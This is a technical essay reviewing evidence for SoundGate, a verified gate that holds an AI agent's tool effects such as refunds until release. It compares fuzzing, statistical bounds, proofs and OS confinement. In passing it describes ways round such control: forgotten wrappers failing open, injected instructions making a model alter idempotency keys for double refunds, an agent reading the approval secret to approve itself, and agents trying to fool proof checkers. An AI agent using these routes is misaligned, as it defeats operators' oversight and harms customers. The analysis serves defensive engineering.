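Bornholt and colleagues simulated such failures for ShardStore using an in-memory disk. Their random test sequences include reboots that keep some unsaved data and lose the rest. After each reboot, the test checks that everything the program had reported as saved is still readable. The tests automatically found a bug that appeared only when a crash lost the second of two pages, the program wrote new data in the same place, and a later clean-up misread the damaged data and discarded the new data.

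They checked crashes and concurrent threads separately because they had no effective automatic method for checking both together. In SoundGate's batched log the two can occur together, since many threads may be waiting for one writer when the power fails. Khan's Loom models cover the gate and its mutex but apparently not this writer, so only the proof sketch and the restart tests cover the server's most intricate concurrent code.

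### Malformed messages

The conformance harness also bypasses the code that turns a line of text into a request. Khan tested that code by *fuzzing*, which means sending a program large numbers of invalid inputs. He sent the live server 180,000 messages of eight kinds:

- random bytes
- invalid text encoding
- text that is not JSON
- JSON with the wrong structure
- fields that are unknown or have the wrong type
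- hostile decisions, such as forged approvals
- requests in an impossible order, such as a decision before any submission
- incomplete or oversized lines

The harness used a *fail-closed* criterion, under which the gate may refuse, ignore or report an error, but must never answer "release". It therefore needed no model to supply the correct answer for each message. After every batch, the harness also checked that some existing held, released and cancelled records were intact. After each kind of message, it checked that the server still answered a valid request. No message produced a release, and the server kept running.

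Almost valid messages are the most dangerous. If a submission's approval flag were the text `"true"` instead of the JSON value `true`, a careless parser might treat the flag as off and release the refund without approval. The messages with wrongly typed fields test for mistakes like this, but only in the variations that the fuzzer generated.

Bornholt and colleagues proved that no sequence of bytes up to a certain length could crash the ShardStore code that reads data from disk, and they fuzzed that code with longer sequences. A similar proof for SoundGate's parser would cover every short message, but it would also need to show that the parser never turns an invalid message into a valid submission.

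The tool wrapper must fail closed too. When Khan never started the gate, the wrapper refused the effect and the tool did not run.

### The replicated version

A gate that fails closed stops all mediated effects while it is down, so Khan also built a version that runs on three servers using Raft, a protocol for agreeing on a single ordered log. The gate replies to a request only after at least two servers have it in their logs. Each server feeds the log to the same unmodified gate code, so they all produce the same records.

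This version is outside the verified part of SoundGate. The proofs and model checks cover a single gate, while a library called openraft provides the code that elects a leader, stores the shared log and transfers copies of the records. In his one failover test, Khan killed the leading server, and a new leader took over within 1.9 seconds. The new leader refused a retry of an earlier release and admitted new effects. All three servers were processes on one machine, and Khan calls the test a demonstration, not a study of possible faults.

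The replicated gate was about eight times as fast as the single gate with its log on disk when one client was sending requests. Khan attributes this to the other two servers keeping their data in memory. However, a power failure affecting all three servers could erase the record of every release, and a failure affecting just one could also lose a record. For example, the leader and server B might record the release of a refund while server C is disconnected. If B then loses power, restarts empty and rejoins with C, the two form a majority without the record and could elect a new leader that releases the same refund again.

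## How much conformance testing shows compared with a proof

Khan's gate and model agreed on 12 million random requests, but these are only a sample of what the gate could receive. Testing can show that a bug exists, or that it is rare. It can never show that there are no bugs, as Edsger Dijkstra remarked and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) repeats. A refinement proof would cover every request, provided that its assumptions are true.

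### The rule of three

Suppose that the gate and the model disagree on a random request with probability p, and that the requests are independent of one another. The probability that they agree on n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

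This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If p were above 3/n, a clean run would have less than a 5 percent chance, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on p. For 12 million requests, the bound is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 4 million, the figure Khan gives.

That is more reassuring when traffic is low. A gate that handles 1,000 requests a day would take about 11 years to reach 4 million. But SoundGate can release about 12,000 effects a second with its log on disk, and at that speed a disagreement could occur every five or six minutes and still be within the bound. The gate may well have no faults at all, but this test could not rule out a fault that rare.

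The rule also applies to software in use. A period with no observed faults rules out only faults that would occur more than about three times in a period of that length. Amazon's old and new authorization engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic, but even that result is consistent with one disagreement every four days.

The rule also requires a run with no disagreements. With one disagreement, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and fixing the fault produces a new program that needs its own tests.

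### Requests that depend on one another

Each request in a trace starts from the records that earlier ones left, so the requests are not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model in which the amount of dependence can vary. If a test fails with probability x, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. If every test repeats the result of the first, that probability is 1 − x for any n, so 12 million successes provide no more evidence than one.

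Khan's harness avoids this extreme by starting each of its 200,000 traces with empty records and new random requests, so it is reasonable to treat the traces as independent, even though the requests within each trace are not. By the rule of three, we can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 200,000 traces, or about one in 67,000, would contain a disagreement.

A trace has 60 requests, and dividing the new bound by 60 gives Khan's figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That figure therefore bounds the chance that a trace first goes wrong at a given request when averaged over all 60 positions, but not at each one individually. If a fault appeared only at the last request, after the records had filled up, that request could go wrong with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, 60 times higher.

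The random run also gives no bound for the 61st request, because no trace had more than 60 requests. A production gate may handle millions of requests without restarting. The exhaustive check covers sequences of any length, but only for two runs and two keys.

### How likely is it that no fault remains?

The rule of three limits how often a fault can show itself, but does not give the probability that the gate has no fault. That calculation needs an estimate from before the tests. For illustration, suppose an assessor initially gives the gate an even chance of being fault-free. If a fault would show up in a fraction q of traces, then after 200,000 clean traces the chance that there is none is 1 / (1 + (1 − q)^200,000):

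| How often the fault would show up, if it existed | Chance that the gate is fault-free |
|---|---|
| 1 trace in 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 trace in 100,000 | 88% |
| 1 trace in a million | 55% |

Passing the tests almost rules out common faults but barely changes the estimated probability of rare ones, which matter more the longer the gate will run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, as the planned period of use grows, a cautious assessor's confidence in failure-free operation falls to the probability that the software is fault-free. A long test without failures may be enough for a short trial, but a proof adds much more for a gate that will guard payments for years, because it can rule out rare faults as well as common ones.

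### Attackers do not choose at random

These figures apply only to requests drawn the way Khan's generator draws them, from eight runs and six keys. Suppose the code stored each key exactly as it arrived but removed trailing spaces before looking it up. A retry whose key ended in a space would never match the earlier release, and the customer would receive two refunds. If none of the six test keys ended in a space, the harness would never find this bug, however long it ran.

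An attacker needs to find such a key only once. If the wrapper builds the key from an order number that the language model supplies, instructions planted in a customer's message could make the model add the space every time. It then doesn't matter how rarely the test generator triggers the fault, only whether any harmful request exists. Unlike random testing, a proof can establish this for the code it covers.

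Testers can narrow the gap by adding hostile keys to the generator or replaying real traffic. Amazon's comparison used customers' actual requests, so its bound applies to ordinary use but not to an attacker who sends requests that no customer has sent.

### When a small exhaustive check generalises

The exhaustive check does not depend on a generator, because it tries every request in every state for two runs and two keys. Its result would extend to any number of runs and keys if the code met two conditions:

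- **Identities are alike.** The code only tests whether two runs or two keys are equal, so renaming them consistently makes no difference to its behaviour.
- **Identities do not interact.** What happens to an effect depends only on its own records and on whether someone has cancelled or closed its run.

Suppose the code and the model disagreed about `refund:17` in run A somewhere in a trace with thousands of identities. Because identities do not interact, the disagreement would remain if the tester deleted every request about other runs and keys. The tester could then rename the run and key to a pair from the small check, since identities are alike. The exhaustive check would cover the resulting trace, and it found no disagreement.

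Both conditions hold for the TLA+ sketch, which has few enough rules that a reader can check this directly. For the Rust code, they are assumptions that small tests cannot establish, because a violation may occur only with more identities than the tests contain.

Suppose a developer saved memory by keeping only the latest 1,000 released identities. The exhaustive check has 4 identities and the random run has 48, so neither would fill the table. Both would pass, and the rule of three would still give 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. In production, the gate would eventually drop a refund's identity from the table, and a late retry would pay the refund again. An attacker could speed this up by making the agent perform 1,000 harmless actions after the refund.

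SoundGate probably has no such limit. After Khan rebuilt its records from a log of 1.7 million releases, the gate still refused the retry he tested. But that test did not compare the gate with the model, and a random run with several thousand identities would be stronger evidence. A reviewer can also search the code for size limits, caches and loops that stop early.

The faulty encoder in *The Prover Is the Judge* is a real example of a small case that did not generalise. It always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest parameter set, so it passed that set's official test values and failed only on larger sets.

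One practical precaution is to keep testing well past the size at which the last fault appeared. Donaldson's group did this with models of two programming languages for graphics processors. Every problem they found appeared in a fairly small example, and much larger searches after the fixes found no more. Of SoundGate's four known defects, the double release and the late rejection need one run and one key, and key reuse needs two runs. Khan does not describe the compaction defect precisely enough to tell what size it needs. His random run therefore goes well past the known sizes, which is encouraging but does not rule out a fault at 49 identities.

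### Where verified systems have failed

Proofs have a different weakness: the code they cover is usually right, and the faults are in what they assume. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet and two similar research systems, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
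| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require exactly-once processing |
| Verification tools | 3 | A badly timed signal could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no bug in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching. The faulty code connecting the verified parts to the rest of the system was typically only a few hundred lines long. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a key by including a line break, and the server then returned wrong values for later requests. SoundGate also reads its requests as lines of text, so its parser may have a similar bug.

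Random tests of C compilers showed a similar pattern in 2011. Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, exposed bugs in the optimising stages of every compiler its developers tried except CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). They did find bugs in CompCert's unproved parts, and some of these bugs made it silently produce wrong code.

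A case from April 2026 concerns lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below 1 gigabyte returns the original. The author of the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems from the code and had Claude attack it over a weekend. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory error in the verified code, but it found two faults outside it:

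- A 156-byte file could crash the program by claiming to contain several exabytes of data. The code that reads archive headers had no proofs and believed the claim.
- Lean's runtime, the library that every compiled Lean program uses, could write past the end of a buffer when a program asked to read nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes.

Agenra and LeanGuard also run compiled Lean, so their guarantees depend on the same runtime. This overflow is unlikely to affect them, because a gate would hardly request a read that large. The archive crash is more relevant to gates, because every gate has some code that reads untrusted requests before the verified part receives them.

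### Disputes about what was verified

It is not always clear whether a bug is in verified or unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in one specification.

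Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. This may be compatible with Kobeissi's account, because Kobeissi revised his paper in June and running code can be correct even when its specification is wrong. But a user who relies on a proof needs the specification to be right too. Bhargavan acknowledges this for HACL*, an older library he worked on, where developers found mistakes in the specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in its unverified C stubs, which make up about 1,800 lines alongside 135,000 lines of generated code.

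He also describes a libcrux bug that he introduced himself, in fallback code that his modern Arm processors never ran. No number of tests on those machines could have exposed it. A bound from the rule of three can miss such bugs too, because all of a harness's traces may come from one machine and one compiler version.

### Faults in the proof checkers

Even a proof checker can accept a false proof. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the part that checks every proof. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and the person who discovered the Lean bug showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another Lean bug that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear checked.

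An honest developer is unlikely to trigger such bugs by accident. Donaldson, whose group has tested verification tools, is not fully convinced that bugs in these tools are a serious danger in practice. The risk is greater when AI agents write the proofs, since some have tried to fool their checkers. Rechecking the final proof with an updated version of Lean and a second checker takes little effort and makes fooling the checkers much harder.

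### Using each method on the other's blind spots

Tests are more useful when they target what a proof assumes. Keel, a checker for proofs about programs that run inside the Linux kernel, has itself been verified by a proof, but its developers still fuzz it. *Keel* (2026) explains that fuzzing cannot add to a proof but does test its assumptions. Keel's proof assumes that the compiled C code behaves on real memory as the proof's model of C predicts. The fuzzing harness also gives the same inputs to an older, unverified checker, in which fuzzing found five bugs.

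Systematic checking can also find bugs that tests miss. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that CBMC, the bounded model checker underlying Kani, found three bugs in libraries that handle JSON and web requests. Memory-error detectors and the libraries' own fuzz tests had missed all three. SoundGate's parser has only been fuzzed, so a bounded check of it could be worthwhile, even though Khan's attempt to check the core with Kani failed.

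### Judging a claim

Khan's proofs cover a model of the admission core, as he states precisely later in the paper. But his abstract calls the core "mechanically verified" and mentions the conformance tests in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that he had proved the Rust code correct. His list of experiments also summarises the tests as "model ≡ code", although they show only that the model and the code agree on the cases tried.

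Proofs about other agent gates also have limits. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses Lean to check theorems about a monitor that keeps a hacking agent within its authorised targets. The theorems hold for any agent, but they assume that the monitor's code is correct and that every action reaches the monitor. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for an agent's long-term memory and has "machine-checked integrity theorems" in its title. The machine-checked part covers only a single user, while the results about communities that share memories rest on written proofs and simulations.

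The number of proved obligations can also be misleading. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports 49,280 proved obligations, but for most modules these show only that the program avoids faults such as overflows, not that it computes the right answer.

SoundGate's evidence justifies the first four descriptions in this table, though its exhaustive testing covers only two runs and two keys. The evidence does not justify "refinement proved", and "verified core" would be accurate only if the word "model" were added.

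| Wording | What must exist to justify it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Model-checked" | A specification, the sizes searched, a complete search, and a check that legitimate actions can pass | Larger sizes; whether the code matches the model |
| "Machine-checked theorems" | The exact theorems and assumptions, in files that others can recheck | Whether any running program matches the model; results proved only on paper |
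| "Tested against the model with no disagreements" | The number of independent traces, the way the generator chose requests, what the harness compared, and which planted faults it caught | Requests the generator could not produce; mistakes that code and model share |
| "Exhaustively tested" | The exact domain, and a count of the states and requests tried | Larger domains, unless identities are alike and do not interact |
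| "Verified core" | A list of the proved functions, and confirmation that those functions are the ones that run | The parser, the log, the network code and everything else around the core |
| "Formally verified" | The property proved, such as "never crashes" or "returns the right verdict" | Every other property |
| "Refinement proved" | A relation between code and model, with a checked proof for the starting state and every operation | The compiler and runtime; mistakes in the model; actions that bypass the gate |

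## What must hold outside the verified gate

Even a complete refinement proof would show only that SoundGate returns "release" when its rules allow it, not that a tool waits for that answer before it sends an e-mail. Khan therefore states that the four properties hold for effects as well as for verdicts if every operation performs its external action only after the gate has returned "release" for its run and key. His proofs and tests of the gate support this conclusion but do not show that operations meet the condition.

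The condition must be read strictly, so that each release covers only one performance of the action. Suppose a refund tool sends a payment request after its release, and its network library automatically resends the request because the reply is slow. The customer may receive two refunds from a single release, because the second request never passes through the gate. Sending the same key with both requests would prevent this if the payment service refuses duplicates.

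Other verified gates depend on the same condition. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity, and Sankar et al. and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar et al. assume it for their Lean gates.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent attaches a proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps to agreed terms such as a budget. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and then makes the call. The paper assumes that the agent affects the world only through calls the Airlock makes, and that nobody can change a call's input after the check. If the agent also had direct access to a mailbox, it could delete messages while an approved tool was reading them. The proof would then rest on a description of what can happen during the call that doesn't include the deletion.

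This isolation is sufficient but not always necessary, because an agent can keep direct access to a service if nothing it can do there would break the terms. SoundGate similarly leaves lookups outside the gate.

### Wrappers, a static check and operating-system limits

The simplest way to meet the condition is by a convention that developers wrap every consequential tool. The wrapper is short, but Khan points out that the main effort is finding all those tools in a large codebase. If developers forget to wrap a tool, it *fails open*, meaning that it works normally, the refund goes out without a release, and no error appears.

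Khan also supplies a linter, which inspects source code without running it and flags direct tool calls that bypass the wrapper. It catches many accidental bypasses, but only for tools that someone has listed.

Operating-system limits apply even if someone forgets to route an action through the gate. Khan tested four kinds on Linux. A *network namespace* gives a process its own private network, set up here so that the process can reach only the gate. An *eBPF* program runs inside the kernel and checks the destination of each connection. *Seccomp* restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel, and *Landlock* restricts the folders it can write to.

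| Safeguard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Tools that developers wrap | Tools they forget |
| Linter | Direct calls to listed tools | Calls chosen at run time, and code inside libraries |
| Network namespace | All network traffic from the process | Files, shared memory and local messages |
| eBPF filter | Network connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Files, shared memory and local messages |
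| Seccomp filter | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Whatever the filter permits |
| Landlock | File writes outside permitted folders | Writes inside those folders |

Khan reran his integrations with all five Python frameworks inside a namespace. They passed the same tests as before, and the kernel refused an outside connection from an unwrapped tool. In the seccomp test, the filter stopped an unwrapped tool from writing a file, opening a local socket or creating shared memory, all of which it could do without the filter. Under such limits a forgotten wrapper *fails closed*, meaning that the tool's first attempt to act produces an error. The developer then learns of the problem from that error rather than from an unexplained refund.

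The limits control where an action can go, not whether the gate has released it. Khan's tests do not expose this problem because the effects in the test programs needed no outside connection, so a tool that could reach only the gate could still finish. A real refund tool has to reach the payment service. If the operator opens that route to the tool's process, a forgotten wrapper fails open again for that service. One solution is to give the payment credentials to a small separate program that sends the request only after the gate releases the action, but the operator then has to trust that program.

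Landlock has the same limitation. In Khan's test, it allowed a released write to the tool's own folder, but it would also have allowed an unreleased one.

Other designs put the monitor itself at this lower level. *Kairos* (2026) places it where data enters and leaves the host computer, because a monitor of tool calls sees only the actions an agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a tool's requests to the kernel before the kernel carries them out. The wider coverage makes each decision harder, because a network message is not labelled with the action it performs, such as a refund for order 17. According to *Kairos*, its monitor can often only approximate where an instruction came from. *AgentBouncer* has a language model judge whether each request is necessary and safe, so a proof about that gate would have to cover the language model.

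### Measuring how much passes through the gate

Claims of complete mediation are easy to make and hard to check, as Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, found with his own. He built a gateway for tool calls into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The first version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew that claim and reported a new count from a rebuilt test program, which listed 59 paths from agents to the system. The gateway mediated 43 of them:

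| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Needs no check | Should be checked but is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten of the unmediated paths only read descriptive data or touch no protected resource. The other six can store or fetch data or exchange messages, and Son plans to add checks to them later. Mediation therefore covers 73 percent of all paths, or 88 percent of those that need it. Because a single open path can be enough to allow a forbidden effect, these percentages are of little use to an operator compared with the list of the six paths that still need checks.

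The new count covers only direct calls from agents to the system, and it is reliable only if the kernel and the compiler that isolates the sandbox work correctly. It describes one version of the software, so someone has to repeat it whenever a developer adds a tool. A comparable measurement for SoundGate would involve listing every tool that can cause an effect, trying each one without a release, and confirming that nothing happens.

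The gateway can also make wrong decisions about the calls it does check. On 101 test calls that Son had labelled himself, it blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones.

### One approved call with several effects

A call that passes through the gate can still do more than the approver expected. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved database command that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The change sets off a trigger, a rule that the database runs automatically after certain changes, and the trigger creates a notification that nobody approved.

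The EffectMatch system runs the command in a transaction that it can undo. It records the resulting changes, compares them with the approved changes, and saves them only if they match. On three database tasks with planted faults, a rule that checked only the submitted command accepted all 27 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and accepted all 9 correct runs.

It also refuses to start the command if it finds a route to lasting changes that it can neither observe nor block. Some outside services, including many payment services, cannot hold changes for inspection, so the comparison can happen only after the change has taken effect, such as after the money has moved.

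### Approvals that come from the approver

SoundGate's model accepts a decision from anyone, so the server must verify who sent it. Khan uses an HMAC, a short code computed from the run, the key, the answer and a secret known to the approver's software. The server recomputes the code before it changes any record. In Khan's test, the server refused forged approvals and rejections and accepted a decision with the correct code.

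The code proves only that the sender had the secret. An intruder who steals the secret or takes control of the approval screen can issue valid approvals, and Khan leaves that case out of scope. The operator must also keep the secret away from every process the agent can read, or the agent could approve its own refunds.

Nor does a valid code show that the approval still fits the facts.

### Facts that are still current when the action commits

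Santos-Grueiro addresses this problem with CommitGate, which builds on his proposal that a service check the approval and perform the action in one indivisible operation. At that moment, CommitGate requires one complete justification: the approval is still in force, the facts are current, the prerequisites are finished, the justification matches the exact effect, and nobody has cancelled the run or branch.

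The parts must also belong together. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8, and two people have approved the same change to it:

| Approval | Ticket version it was given for | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | No, withdrawn |

A program that checked each requirement separately would find that approval number 3 is in force and that the ticket version matches the one in approval number 4. It would then make the change, even though no current approval covers version 8. CommitGate labels each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and rejects combinations of evidence from different approvals.

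Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models that edited tickets through LangChain. While an approval was pending, the test changed the ticket or the permission to edit it. LangChain did not reread either before resuming the approved call, and it applied all 28 writes without valid authority. The models could not respond to the change because LangChain did not consult them before resuming. In the matching runs, CommitGate refused all 28 writes.

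Stricter checks also block some harmless work. His ticket policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so changing a field the agent had never read was enough to cause a refusal. When a model asked for two edits in one message and a person approved both, the first edit advanced the version and invalidated the second approval, even though the person may well have wanted both. In a separate test, checking only the facts relevant to each effect allowed nine harmless cases that a service-wide version counter refused.

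The problem is harder when one service holds the approval and another performs the action. In that case, CommitGate's approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the other service uses up as it performs the action. Withdrawing the approval while the reservation is valid may not stop the action. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but can block legitimate actions. In one desktop test with sixteen workers changing separate records, every action succeeded with a ten-second limit, but almost none did with a limit of a tenth of a second.

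Santos-Grueiro proved the rule in Lean, assuming that the services supplying the facts are honest and that every protected effect passes through the check. The proofs do not cover his Python services. A fact can also be false from the start. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address while the gate follows its rule correctly.

### The software underneath

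Even with its proofs and tests, SoundGate relies on a trusted base, the parts that are assumed to work correctly. Khan lists Rust's compiler and standard library, the JSON parser, the operating system's networking and scheduling, the disk's ability to keep saved data, the HMAC code and the test harness. An operator who adds confinement also relies on the kernel features that enforce it.

Khan argues that most faults in these parts are safe, because a damaged, lost or delayed request produces no release. He names two exceptions. A fault could change the verdict in the gate's reply, though a fixed list of permitted replies reduces this risk. A collection could also wrongly report that a record is missing, and the conformance tests check for this error.

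His list of exceptions seems too short. It omits two faults described earlier, either of which could let a forbidden refund through. A parser could misread the approval flag as off, or a disk could lose a release it had reported as saved.

### Failures that block and failures that release

Most of these assumptions can fail in two directions:

| Assumption | Failure that blocks a legitimate action | Failure that lets a forbidden one happen |
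|---|---|---|
| Every effect waits for a release | A confined tool has no wrapper | An unconfined tool has no wrapper |
| Approvals come from the approver | The approver loses the secret | Someone else obtains it |
| Facts are true and current | An irrelevant change invalidates an approval | The owner withdraws an approval after the last check |
| Keys are stable across retries and differ between effects | Two effects share a key | A retry gets a new key |
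| The underlying software works | The gate crashes or a connection drops | A release record disappears |

The last column usually matters more for irreversible actions, so Khan makes effects wait when SoundGate is down. Waiting also has drawbacks, since customers get no refunds during an outage and operators may be tempted to switch the gate off.

Khan recommends checking whether a framework's call identifiers stay the same when a call is retried before using them as keys. The check is worth repeating after each upgrade.

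Blocked actions tend to come to light because someone complains, for instance about a missing refund. A forbidden release may go unnoticed for weeks, so the operator has to look for it, for example by comparing the payment service's own records with the gate's log. A payment with no matching release means some path bypasses the gate, and two payments for one release mean a tool or one of its libraries repeated the request.
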